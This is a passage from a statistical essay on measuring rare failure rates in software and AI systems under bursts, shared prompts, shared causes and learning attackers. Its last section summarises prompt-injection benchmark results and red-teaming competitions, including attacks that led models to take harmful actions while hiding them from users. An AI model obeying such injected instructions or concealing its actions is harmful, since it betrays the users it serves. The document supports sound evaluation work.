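A confidence sequence needs the same change of target. In the betting intervals described earlier, the game against a candidate rate q is fair only if q is the failure rate on every trial. When p_t varies between trials, no single q is the true rate, so there is no fixed value for the confidence sequence to cover.

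Chugg and Ramdas (2025) note in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* that most earlier work required a shared mean, although the mean drifts in many applications. Their intervals contain the average of the conditional means so far, at all times simultaneously, however those means change. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) had already targeted the same average without requiring independence or a common mean. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives a version for this average whose guarantee is exact only in the limit of many observations.

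Testers must check which target a method covers, because new methods still differ on this. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (October 2026) allows dependent observations but requires their conditional mean to stay constant, and it explicitly does not claim to cover an average of varying means. For pass/fail trials, a constant conditional mean rules out any dependence.

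The general formulas are less precise when failures are rare. Chugg and Ramdas show that when trials are independent, the width of their interval eventually scales with a quantity that is close to the standard deviation for moderately varied data but larger for very skewed data. For trials that fail once in 1,000 times, which are extremely skewed, this quantity is about 3.4 times the standard deviation. The 2018 formula, which Chugg and Ramdas reproduce, works better for rare failures. With common settings for its two free parameters (η = 2 and s = 1.4), 42 failures in 40,000 trials give an interval from about 0.0002 to 0.0019.

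For rare failures we can do better still by turning the proof for k/N into a bet. For any positive number θ, let a gambler's fortune start at 1, and after each trial multiply it by e^((1 − θ)p_t), and also by θ if the trial failed. The average multiplier is at most 1, so by Ville's inequality the fortune has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Splitting the starting money among many values of θ, according to a gamma distribution with shape and rate both 1/2, gives a total of

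e^T · √(1/2) · Γ(S + 1/2) / (√π · (T + 1/2)^(S + 1/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, available in standard software. The total depends only on the number of failures, S, and the sum of the rates, T. The tester knows S and keeps every T for which the total is below 20. For 42 failures, T must lie between 24.1 and 67.1, so after 40,000 trials the average rate over the run lies between 0.00060 and 0.00168. This holds under any dependence and at any stopping point.

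The interval is narrower than the 0.00052 to 0.00187 from the earlier bets, which assumed a constant rate. This is because of how the gamblers bet, not because dependence makes the problem easier. These gamblers bet mostly on rates within a small factor of each candidate, while the earlier ones spread their money over all rates from 0 to 1.

### Ruling out a rate that never drops

A tester can also draw conclusions about the individual rates, without averaging. Suppose someone claims that p_t was at least q on every trial. To get a clean run of n trials, the system has to pass the first, then the second given that it passed the first, and so on. Each of these steps has probability at most 1 − q, so

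P(no failure in n trials) ≤ (1 − q)^n.

If p_t is always at least q, the wait for k failures is no more likely to exceed any given length than it would be for independent trials at rate q. To see why, we can draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each trial and let the trial fail if the number is at most p_t. An imaginary independent system uses the same numbers but fails only when the number is at most q. Whenever the imaginary system fails, the real one fails too, so the real system's k-th failure comes no later.

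After 2,995 clean trials, the tester can reject the claim that the rate was at least 1 in 1,000 on every trial, because a clean run that long would then have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The upper bounds for all unfinished tests can still be read this way. For example, if a test reaches its cap of 53,200 trials with 10 failures, the tester can reject the claim that the rate was at least 0.00032 on every trial.

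A clean run of 2,995 trials is evidence against a failure rate that never drops below 1 in 1,000. It also limits the average rate, since the probability that n trials all pass while their conditional rates average more than 3/n is at most 5%. The proof is similar to that of the guarantee for k/N, but uses a quantity that equals e^T until a trial fails and zero from then on. The rate could still have been above 1 in 1,000 at times, or be above it now. For example, a system that fails half the time on one trial in a million, and never otherwise, will probably pass all 2,995. The rate could also be high for a different user, as in the example of the provider with two versions.

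With the inequalities reversed, the tester can reject the claim that the rate stayed low. If p_t is at most q throughout, failures come no faster than in independent trials at rate q. So the exact interval for 42 failures in 40,000 trials, 0.00076 to 0.00139, is still meaningful when the rate varies. The tester can reject the claim that the rate never rose above the lower limit, and the claim that it never fell below the upper limit, each with an error probability of at most 2.5%.

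### An adversary with a known range of choices

A tester who knows the limits within which p_t can move can draw stronger conclusions, even when someone is choosing p_t to mislead the test. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) studies a tester who must decide between two hypotheses, each a set of probability distributions. An adversary sees all earlier results and chooses the distribution of the next observation from the true hypothesis's set. The tester knows both sets but not the adversary's choices, and may stop at any time.

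For pass/fail trials, one hypothesis might be that p_t always stays between 1 in a million and 1 in 2,000, and the other that it always stays between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2. The test uses the two failure rates, one from each range, that are hardest to tell apart, here 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000. The tester starts a running product at 1, doubles it after each failure, and multiplies it by 0.999/0.9995 after each pass. The tester chooses the higher range if the product reaches 20 and the lower range if it falls to 1/20.

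The adversary can't push the error probability above 5%, whichever range is the true one. If it is the lower range, each trial multiplies the total by at most 1 on average, whatever rate the adversary picks, so the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If it is the higher range, the same argument applies to the reciprocal of the total. The bounds that Modak and colleagues prove also limit how much the adversary can prolong the test. In this example, they imply fewer than 20,000 trials on average in either case.

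They show that no test can do much better by considering an adversary who ignores the results and uses the hardest pair of distributions on every trial. As the permitted error probability shrinks, even this adversary forces any test to take essentially as many trials as theirs. To leading order, then, an adversary gains nothing from seeing earlier results. Because it can stop early, the sequential test in the example needs about a quarter as many trials as a fixed-length test when the error probabilities are very small. Both error probabilities still fall at these rates if the tester has to finish within a set number of trials with high probability, rather than only on average.

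These results assume that the two sets of distributions do not overlap. If the lower range extended to 1 in 1,000, an adversary could choose that rate under either hypothesis, and no number of trials would distinguish the two. The adversary must also stay within one range throughout the trials. An adversary who alternates between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000 satisfies neither hypothesis, but the test will still accept one of them.

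In return, the conclusion covers more than the average rate over the run. Each hypothesis concerns every trial, including those after the test ends, so a tester who correctly decides for the lower range also knows that later rates will stay at or below 1 in 2,000. This depends on the assumption that the rate can't leave its range. If an attacker is still learning, the tester would have to justify an upper limit on p_t before seeing how high the attacker can raise it.

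## Clustered trials and bursts of failures

When earlier trials affect later ones, the failure count tracks the average conditional failure rate over the run. Most testers want the long-run rate, and these rates can differ widely even when nobody is trying to mislead the test. For example, a system may fail in bursts, many trials may share a prompt, or a single cause may affect the whole test. The *design effect* is the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance of an estimate compared with independent trials. In each of these cases, it measures how much precision the tester loses.

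### Bursts

A failure can leave a system in a state that makes the next failure likely. In the simplest model, the trial after a failure also fails with a fixed probability λ, so a burst contains m = 1/(1 − λ) failures on average. With λ = 0.8, m is 5. Klotz published this model in 1973, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies it to software for nuclear reactors and self-driving cars.

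Suppose the long-run failure rate stays at p. The average gap between failures is then still 1/p, but most gaps last a single trial and the others are very long. A gap leads to a new burst with probability 1/m, and such a gap averages about m/p trials. The long gaps are nearly exponential, so their mean square is twice the square of their mean. Counting the short gaps as zero, the mean square of all gaps is about

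(1/m) · 2(m/p)² = 2m/p².

Subtracting the square of the mean, 1/p², leaves a variance of (2m − 1)/p² for each gap. N is the sum of k gaps, so its relative variance is about

(2m − 1)/k,

compared with 1/k for independent trials. The design effect is therefore 2m − 1, or 9 for bursts of five. In such a test, 388 failures come from only about 78 bursts. If every burst contained exactly five failures, the design effect would be 5, and the varying lengths of the bursts add the other 4.

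For k = 388, the relative standard deviation rises from 5% to 15%, and the chance that the estimate is within 10% of the long-run rate falls from 95% to about 49%. Restoring the 95% chance takes nine times as many failures, or about 3.5 million trials at a rate of 1 in 1,000. For k = 42 and a tolerance of 50%, the chance falls from 99% to about 77%.

| Average burst, m | Design effect | Chance that 388 failures give an estimate within 10% | Failures needed for 95% | Clean trials needed for an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 |
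|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 388 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 74% | 1,164 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 9 | 49% | 3,492 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 19 | 35% | 7,372 | 30,000 |

The last column grows in proportion to m because a clean run shows only that no burst has begun, and bursts of five begin a fifth as often as failures occur. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a run of 2,995 trials has a 5% chance of being clean if the trials are independent and a 55% chance if failures come in bursts of five. This is consistent with the earlier result that a clean run of this length is evidence against a conditional failure rate that never drops below 1 in 1,000. With bursts of five, the conditional rate is 0.8 just after a failure but drops to about 1 in 5,000 the rest of the time.

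These two values also explain why the estimate can miss the long-run rate even though it stays close to the average conditional rate over the run. Suppose the 388th failure comes early, at trial 300,000. The estimate is then 0.00129. The average conditional rate over those trials is about 0.00123, because 387 of them came straight after a failure and had a rate of 0.8. An unlucky cluster of bursts raises both the failure count and this average, so the estimate is only 5% above the average but 29% above the long-run rate of 0.001.

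Salako and Zhao's model also covers the case where a failure is less likely right after another failure, with λ below p. This helps a tester little when failures are rare. Even if λ is zero, so that no failure directly follows another, the variance falls by only 0.2% at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

### Why software fails in bursts

Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, traced bursts of failures to the clustering of the inputs that trigger each fault. The experiments used 30 known faults in two Fortran programs, which different teams had written to decide when a nuclear reactor should shut down. For each fault, Bishop started from a set of input values that caused a failure, varied two of the values at a time, and plotted which combinations also failed. The failing inputs formed connected regions for all 30 faults, so an input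 close to one that fails is likely to fail too.

Whether this matters depends on how the inputs change. When Bishop drew new random inputs for every cycle, the lengths of failure-free runs fitted a constant failure rate. The lengths of failure streaks did not for about half the faults, because those faults corrupted values that the program carried into its next cycle. Bishop then let each input drift by a small random step per cycle, as temperatures and pressures do in a real reactor. The average failure rate barely changed, but the lengths of failure-free runs now followed a power law, with the frequency of runs of exactly n cycles proportional to n raised to a power between −1.2 and −1.8. The program was most likely to fail again just after recovering, when its inputs were still near the faulty region. With steps averaging 10% of the input range, the failure rate levelled off after about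 100 failure-free cycles, well below its overall average.

Smaller steps make both the failures and the intervals between them last longer. If the inputs change half as fast, the program takes twice as long to reach a faulty region and twice as long to leave it. The proportion of failing cycles stays the same, so a tester can't detect the change from the average alone, but m doubles. If m goes from 5 to 10, the design effect goes from 9 to 19. Bishop cautions that many of the 30 faults were large and had been caught by developers before release, so they may not be typical of the faults that remain in finished software.

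*Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation* (Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, 2000) also uses a two-state chain, and adds the time that each run of the program takes. It compares software whose failures cluster with software whose runs fail independently, giving both the same chance of failing after a successful run. The clustered software fails more often and at less regular intervals, so assuming independence makes it look more reliable than it is. In the example with bursts of five, the chance of failing after a successful run is 1 in 5,000, but the failure rate over all trials is 1 in 1,000.

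Engineers had long doubted the usual assumption that trials are independent. Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1994), in *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis*, called independence between successive executions "often false" and warned that the assumption could distort results significantly. Language models can also fail in bursts, because a conversation that has gone wrong can stay wrong for several turns and an overloaded server can spoil every answer for a minute.

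### Many samples from one prompt

Testers of language models often sample the same prompt many times, because writing a new prompt costs more than running an old one. Let m now be the number of samples per prompt. Each prompt has its own failure rate, P, which varies from prompt to prompt around an average of p. Even if the samples are independent once the prompt is given, two samples from the same prompt are correlated, because they share the same P. Their correlation is

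ρ = Var(P) / (p(1 − p)).

The design effect follows from adding up variances. The number of failures in m samples has m variances of p(1 − p) and m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p), one for each ordered pair of samples. The total is

m p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the m samples from a prompt were independent, the variance of their failure count would be m p(1 − p), so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 samples per prompt and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 5.95. If the tester takes the prompts in random order and stops after 388 failures, the chance that the estimate is within 10% of the true failure rate falls from 95% to about 58%. Getting back to 95% requires about 2,300 failures.

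When failures are rare, even a correlation of 0.05 means that failure probabilities differ greatly between prompts. At p = 0.001, the standard deviation of P is 0.007, seven times its average. After one failure on a prompt, the next sample from it fails with probability 0.051, about fifty times the average rate.

Extra samples from the same prompts soon stop helping. With J prompts, the variance of the estimated rate is

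p(1 − p) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / J.

Increasing m shrinks only the second term in the bracket. At ρ = 0.05, going from 50 to 100 samples per prompt lowers the variance by 14%, whereas doubling the number of prompts halves it.

The order of the trials also affects the estimate, because a stop-after-k test may end before it has reached all the prompts. Suppose there are ten topics, of which one fails once in 100 trials and the others never fail, and the tester plans to run 10,000 trials on each topic in turn. The average failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the bad topic comes first, the 42nd failure occurs after about 4,200 trials and the estimate is 0.01, ten times the true average. If it comes last, the 42nd failure occurs after about 94,200 trials and the estimate is 0.00045, less than half the true average.

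*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes this problem in a real test of a reactor protection system. The engineers generated emergencies at random but, for convenience, ran them in batches, one for each type of accident. Such a test can't stop at its first failure, because that failure might not have come first in a random order. The engineers had to finish the planned set before drawing a conclusion.

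### Measuring the uncertainty between prompts

A *standard error* is an estimate, computed from the data, of how much a result would vary if someone repeated the test. The ordinary formula treats every sample as independent. Economists and survey statisticians have long used a clustered version, and Miller brought it into language-model evaluation in 2024. The tester computes how far each result lies from the overall average, adds up these deviations within each prompt, and only then squares and sums them:

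standard error = (1/n) · √( Σ over prompts of (sum of deviations within the prompt)² ).

When samples from the same prompt tend to fail together, their deviations add up in the inner sum and increase the standard error. If 100 prompts with 100 samples each produce ten failures, all on one prompt, the estimated failure rate is 0.001. The ordinary standard error is 0.00032, while the clustered one is 0.00099, three times as large and about equal to the estimate.

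Clustered standard errors don't help if none of the sampled prompts can fail. Suppose 1% of all possible prompts fail at a rate of 0.1 and the rest never fail. A random set of 100 prompts then has a 37% chance of containing no bad ones. In that case, all 10,000 samples drawn from the set pass, and the clustered and unclustered standard errors are both zero. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0003, which is below the true average failure rate of 0.001. If the trials were independent and failed at that average rate, the chance of 10,000 passes in a row would be about 1 in 22,000.

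In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), Broadwater, an independent researcher, tested GPT-4o and three smaller models, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The test used 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a set of requests covering many kinds of risk, with five prompts from each of 18 categories. Broadwater sampled each prompt at temperature zero, first three times, as an ordinary benchmark might, and then 100 times. Another model judged the answers.

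With three samples per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 samples, every model failed at least once on more prompts, and failures appeared in many more categories. Part of this increase comes simply from drawing more samples, since a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 3% chance of failing at least once in three samples and a 63% chance in 100. Counting all unwanted outputs, including failures to refuse and gibberish, Gemma failed in 19.5% of its 9,000 answers and GPT-OSS in 7.8%. Because failures were so common, the experiment is better evidence of how prompts differ than of how to measure a rate of 1 in 1,000.

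Broadwater models the samples as independent but concedes that shared model state, temporary server conditions or rate limits could correlate them, which would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. To compare temperatures, the paper uses a bootstrap over prompts, which repeatedly resamples the original 90 prompts, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the failure rate changes. Like clustered standard errors, this method treats the prompt as the unit, so it accounts for differences between prompts.

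The size of this effect depends on ρ. If ρ were 0.5, the 9,000 answers from GPT-OSS would be equivalent to 178 independent ones. The 95% margin of error around its 7.8% rate would be 3.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if the answers were independent. A high correlation is plausible at temperature zero, where a model tends to repeat itself.

Broadwater also reports that estimates settle after 20 to 50 samples per prompt and suggests stopping there. This is reasonable if only the 90 prompts matter. But the running estimate settles at the average for those prompts, and its stability doesn't show how much the average would differ for another 90.

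### From one attempt to many

Unequal prompts also spoil predictions about repeated attempts. Take the same population, in which 1% of prompts fail at a rate of 0.1 and the rest never do, so that the average rate is 0.001. A tester who assumes that every prompt has the average rate predicts that

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

of prompts will fail at least once in 100 attempts. In fact only the bad prompts can fail. Nearly all of them will do so within 100 attempts, so the true figure is 1%.

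The error is always in this direction. The chance that a prompt passes all n attempts, (1 − P)ⁿ, is a convex function of its failure rate P, so the average chance across prompts with unequal rates is at least as high as the chance at the average rate. Unequal rates therefore leave more prompts with no failures than equal rates with the same average would, and the failures are concentrated on the remaining prompts. Here each bad prompt fails about ten times in 100 attempts.

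Inferring the per-attempt failure rate from results over many attempts produces the opposite error. A tester who learns that 1% of prompts failed at least once in 100 attempts, and who assumes that all prompts fail at the same rate, will infer a rate of about 0.0001 per attempt, which is a tenth of the true average.

The chance of seeing a failure depends on whether the attempts share a prompt. A user who sends 100 different prompts, drawn at random, has a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure, because each attempt draws a new failure rate. A user who sends one randomly chosen prompt 100 times has a 1% chance. Someone who keeps using one of the bad prompts is almost certain to see a failure. The average rate across prompts is 0.001 throughout, but that alone is not enough to predict any of these results.

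The average failure rate is enough to predict the expected number of failures. Broadwater multiplies the estimated rate by the number of uses to get this number. The calculation doesn't require independence, though Broadwater describes it as assuming so, because averages add up whether or not the events are independent. A million uses at an average rate of 0.001 will bring 1,000 failures on average if the mix of prompts in use matches the mix in the test. Dependence affects how far the actual number may stray from 1,000 and how many users the failures hit.

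### One cause behind the whole test

Differences between prompts eventually average out in a test of many prompts, but the effect of a cause that acts on every trial does not. A test usually involves one version of the model, one configuration and one judge, so all its trials form a single cluster in the formula. The cluster size is then the length of the test, n, and the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, grows linearly with n, so the variance of the estimate never falls below ρp(1 − p).

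Suppose a company runs a model in two equally common configurations, one failing at a rate of 0.0005 and the other at 0.0015, so the average rate in use is 0.001. If the tester happens to get only one of them, after 388 failures the tester knows its rate to within about 10%, but that rate is 50% below or above the average.

The correlation between trials in this example is only 0.00025, but in a test of 388,000 trials it produces a design effect of about 98. A tester could not detect it by comparing neighbouring trials, because the trials within either configuration are independent.

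A judge can shift all the results in the same way. A judge that correctly labels 99.9% of harmless answers still wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of them, which adds about 0.001 to the measured failure rate. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the measured rate will be about twice as high.

In Broadwater's results, changing the judging rules alone greatly changed the failure rates. GPT-OSS failed 1.3% of the time when only harmful answers counted as failures, 1.7% when answers that should have been refusals also counted, and 7.8% when gibberish counted too. Under the same three definitions, Gemma's failure rate was 4.2, 11.4 and 2.5 times that of GPT-OSS. Each model's figures come from the same 9,000 answers, and a longer test would not show which definition suits a given use.

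### Doubting independence after a clean test

A shared cause is especially dangerous when a test finds no failures. In a companion paper on reactor protection systems, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider the extreme case λ = 1, in which the result of the first trial determines the rest. The chance of passing every trial is then 1 − p, regardless of the number of trials. A system that fails slightly more often than 1 in 10,000 has almost a 99.99% chance of passing them all. Salako and Zhao write that something close to this could happen if the test cases are easier than real use, or if the procedure that checks the answers overlooks failures.

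Few testers believe their trials are perfectly correlated, but many can't rule it out. Salako and Zhao therefore study assessors who give a 5% probability to positive correlation between trials, without saying how strong it would be. Of all the prior distributions that fit the assessor's stated beliefs, their method picks the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the test. As failure-free trials accumulate, this confidence first rises almost as it would under independence, then peaks and falls towards zero. They prove that this happens for any nonzero probability of positive correlation, however small, when the prior for the failure rate is continuous.

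In a simplified example, the requirement is a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The assessor assigns an 85% probability to the trials being independent with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, 10% to their being independent with a rate of 1 in 1,000, and 5% to their being perfectly correlated with a rate of 1 in 5,000.

| Clean trials | Probability that the system meets the requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85% |
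| 10,000 | 94% |
| 100,000 | 86% |
| 300,000 | 46% |
| 1 million | 0.1% |

The first 10,000 clean trials nearly rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so confidence rises. But even a good system, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, should fail occasionally if its trials are independent. A clean run of a million trials would be very surprising for such a system, whereas perfect correlation between trials easily explains it.

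It may seem perverse to trust a system less because it never fails. The result depends on giving no probability to a system without faults, which would also explain an endless clean run. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao let the assessor believe that the software may be perfect. If θ is the initial probability of perfection, φ the probability of positive correlation and b the required bound, the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs approaches

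θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ)

as clean trials accumulate. With θ = 70%, φ = 5% and b = 1 in 10,000, this is 93%. Further testing can't raise it, because perfect software and perfectly correlated trials would both go on passing. The assessor has to look elsewhere, for example by checking whether the procedure that scores the answers can detect a failure planted on purpose.

A language model is unlikely to be perfect, so this seldom helps. But a failure among many passes disproves perfect correlation, and Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then grow towards certainty. In some cases, a record with a few failures supports confidence in a system more than a failure-free record of the same length. Each additional failure still means more testing, especially if it directly follows another. A stop-after-k test that finishes has therefore ruled out perfect correlation, but not milder shared causes, such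 as the choice between two configurations, because either configuration produces a mixture of failures and passes.

Shared causes can also link one test to the next. The protection system that Littlewood and Wright describe had to pass 4,603 trials without a failure, which gives 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 if the trials are independent. They call independence "clearly an idealisation" but assume it because reactor emergencies are far apart and a restart probably clears the system's memory. They are mainly concerned with what to require after a failure, once the developers have repaired the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the test, giving no credit for earlier successes.

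Restarting the test from zero after a repair ignores the evidence from the failure. An early failure may reflect careless development or an overcomplicated design, and the repaired version has the same developers and design. Littlewood and Wright therefore count the trials and failures from before the repair. Starting from a uniform prior, they require 4,602 trials in total if none fails, 6,635 if one fails and 8,402 if two fail. If trial 1,000 fails, the repaired software must pass another 5,635 trials, which is more than the 4,602 originally required.

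With this rule, a failure near the end of the first test still leads to a shorter second test, which can be as short as 2,033 trials. Littlewood and Wright prefer a rule based on the probability that the system will complete a set number of future uses without failing. Under that rule, the next failure-free run must always be longer than the last. Both rules assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. Littlewood and Wright accept that this isn't cautious enough, since a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

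## Attackers who learn from earlier attempts

Bursts, shared prompts and shared causes make a long-run failure rate harder to measure, but the rate still exists, and a tester who samples enough bursts, prompts or configurations will get close to it. An attacker who learns is a different problem. Each attempt tells the attacker something about what to try next, so the attacker moves the conditional failure rate, p_t, on purpose and usually upward. The system then has no single failure rate for the count to approach. (An attacker's success is a failure of the system, so the tester scores it as 1.)

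### One discovery, then reuse

Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability 0.001 on each attempt until the first success, then reuses the method that worked, which succeeds half the time. The tester stops after k = 20 failures, meaning successful attacks. The first takes 1,000 attempts on average and the other 19 average two each, so the total number of attempts, N, averages 1,038.

The estimate k/N varies widely from run to run. In 5% of runs, the attacker makes the discovery within about 50 attempts, and the estimate is 0.22 or more. In another 5%, the discovery takes about 3,000 attempts or more, and the estimate is below 0.007. The estimates from the central 90% of runs therefore span a factor of more than 30, compared with a factor of about two for 20 independent failures.

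The result depends almost entirely on the wait for the first success, which has a standard deviation of about 1,000 attempts, while the other 19 waits together have one of about six. The 20 successes therefore provide only as much information as one. A tester who knew how this attacker behaved would estimate the discovery rate from the first success alone. If it came at attempt 700, the exact 95% interval for that rate would run from 0.00004 to 0.0053.

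The estimate still stays near the average conditional rate over the run, as it does under any dependence. That average is about 0.21 when the discovery comes at attempt 52 and about 0.007 when it comes at attempt 2,995, but no individual attempt has either rate.

### Steady improvement

Now suppose that the attacker gets a little better with every attempt, so that p_t = t/1,000,000. The rates of the first n attempts add up to about n²/2,000,000. The k-th failure comes when this sum is close to k, which gives

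N ≈ √(2,000,000 k) and k/N ≈ √(k/2,000,000).

The reported rate is about 0.0046 at k = 42 and 0.0092 at k = 168, so waiting for four times as many failures doubles the reported rate. The failure rate on the last attempt is always about twice that rate.

Repeated runs agree closely in this case. N grows only with the square root of the summed rates, so its relative spread is about 8% at k = 42, half of what independent trials would give. This agreement makes the result more misleading. The usual 95% intervals are 0.0033 to 0.0061 for 42 failures and 0.0078 to 0.0106 for 168. Because they don't overlap, anyone comparing the two tests would conclude that the system had become weaker between them, even though the system and the attacker are the same in both.

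| Failures, k | One discovery: median estimate | One discovery: central 90% of runs | Steady improvement: typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.027 | 0.007 to 0.22 | 0.0032 |
| 42 | 0.054 | 0.014 to 0.31 | 0.0046 |
| 168 | 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.44 | 0.0092 |
| 388 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.47 | 0.014 |

Fixing the number of attempts in advance doesn't help. A test of 1,000 attempts by the steadily improving attacker has a 61% chance of ending without a failure. If it does, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003, which the attacker's success rate passes at attempt 3,000.

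The rate can also fall during a test, because attackers run out of ideas or give up, or because developers fix what the test exposes. Suppose a developer blocks an attack after the 21st failure, which cuts the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The first 21 failures take 21,000 attempts on average and the next 21 take 210,000, so the estimate from a test with k = 42 is about 0.00018. This is less than a fifth of the old rate and nearly twice the new one.

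### Measured success by number of attempts

AI developers have begun to publish how often attackers succeed within a given number of attempts. Most of these figures concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads, such as an email or a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers got through the defences of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

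VentureBeat took figures for the later Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with extra safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports results from Gray Swan's later benchmark. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with one attempt and 5.5% within 15, while the rates for Opus 5 were 0.2% and 2.0%. For Muse Spark, the best model from any other developer, the rate within 15 attempts was 16.5%.

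The table compares these figures with 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p.

| Model and test | One attempt | Measured later | Independent attempts at one rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
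| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

Every measurement is below the prediction, by more than rounding of the single-attempt rates can explain, so the curves don't fit independent attempts at one common rate. They may fit independent attempts whose success rate differs between scenarios, which lowers the chance of success over many attempts just as unequal prompts do. For example, if attacks on Opus 4.5 had a 7.5% chance of success per attempt in 63% of scenarios and never succeeded in the rest, attackers would succeed 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within 100. These rates are all within half a percentage point of the measured ones, and they assume no learning.

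That doesn't mean the attackers learned nothing. Learning raises the rate as an attacker goes on, but the scenarios still unbroken after many attempts are increasingly the hard ones, which lowers it. A curve that pools all scenarios shows only the net effect. Anthropic lists the Opus 4.6 tests under robustness against adaptive attackers, and that curve falls further below the independent prediction than the Opus 5 curve does. (It may also rest on very few scenarios, since 78.6% and 57.1% are exactly what 11 and 8 successes in 14 would give. With 11 out of 14, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 95%.)

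Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn unequal rates into a forecasting method. They assume that each harmful request has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that attempts on the same request are independent. The proportion of requests that resist all N attempts then shrinks as a power of N, which gives

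success within N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α).

A small α means that many requests have success rates close to zero, so overall success rises slowly with more attempts. The method used 100 attempts per request to predict success within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The attempts could all run in parallel, so the forecast applies to an attacker who doesn't learn from earlier attempts.

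Such forecasts also depend on the assumed distribution of rates. A beta distribution that matches the first and last Opus 4.5 figures predicts about 84% success within 1,000 attempts, while the two-group distribution above predicts 63%. The two-group distribution fits the middle figure better, but three figures are too few to choose between them confidently.

Some ways of computing the chance of success within N attempts ignore the order of the attempts, which removes learning from the data. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) computes the chance that N attempts drawn at random from M stored attempts, s of them successful, include a success. Averaged over all orders of the attempts, the first success comes at attempt (M + 1)/(s + 1). For the attacker who makes one discovery, with 20 successes in 1,038 attempts, this method gives a first success at about attempt 49 and a 25% chance of success within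 15 attempts. The discovery actually takes 1,000 attempts on average, and the chance of making it within 15 is 1.5%. The estimates differ because shuffling the attempts spreads the later successes over the whole record, as though the attacker had known what to do from the start.

The paper also warns against counting one attempt many times. In one part of its data, the stored responses were genuine but all copies of a single attempt, so they could not represent a search. It recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

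### Public competitions

Public competitions use human attackers, who learn from earlier attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. When the organisers then tried a subset of the attacks in a separate test, success approached 100% within ten queries for most models, including some that had not been in the competition. The competition rate includes the failed attempts people made while searching for attacks that worked, while the later rate mostly measures success with attacks already found.

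*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of this in the model's reply to the user.

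For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Independent attempts with a constant success rate would produce this pattern, but so could attackers who learn, because participants joined at different times and moved freely between models and scenarios. A beginner's attempts on one scenario could balance an expert's on another. For several models, the count rose more steeply between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, which Dziemian and colleagues think may reflect the discovery and reuse of effective strategies.

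Other results are closer to the model of one discovery. In the largest group of similar attacks, one participant had 63 successes with near copies of one template, across 21 of 41 scenarios and nine models. When the organisers took attacks that had succeeded on the sturdier models and reran each on the same model, at least half worked again, which is about the reuse rate assumed above. The competition's count understates reuse because the organisers removed exact repeats of an attack on the same model and scenario.

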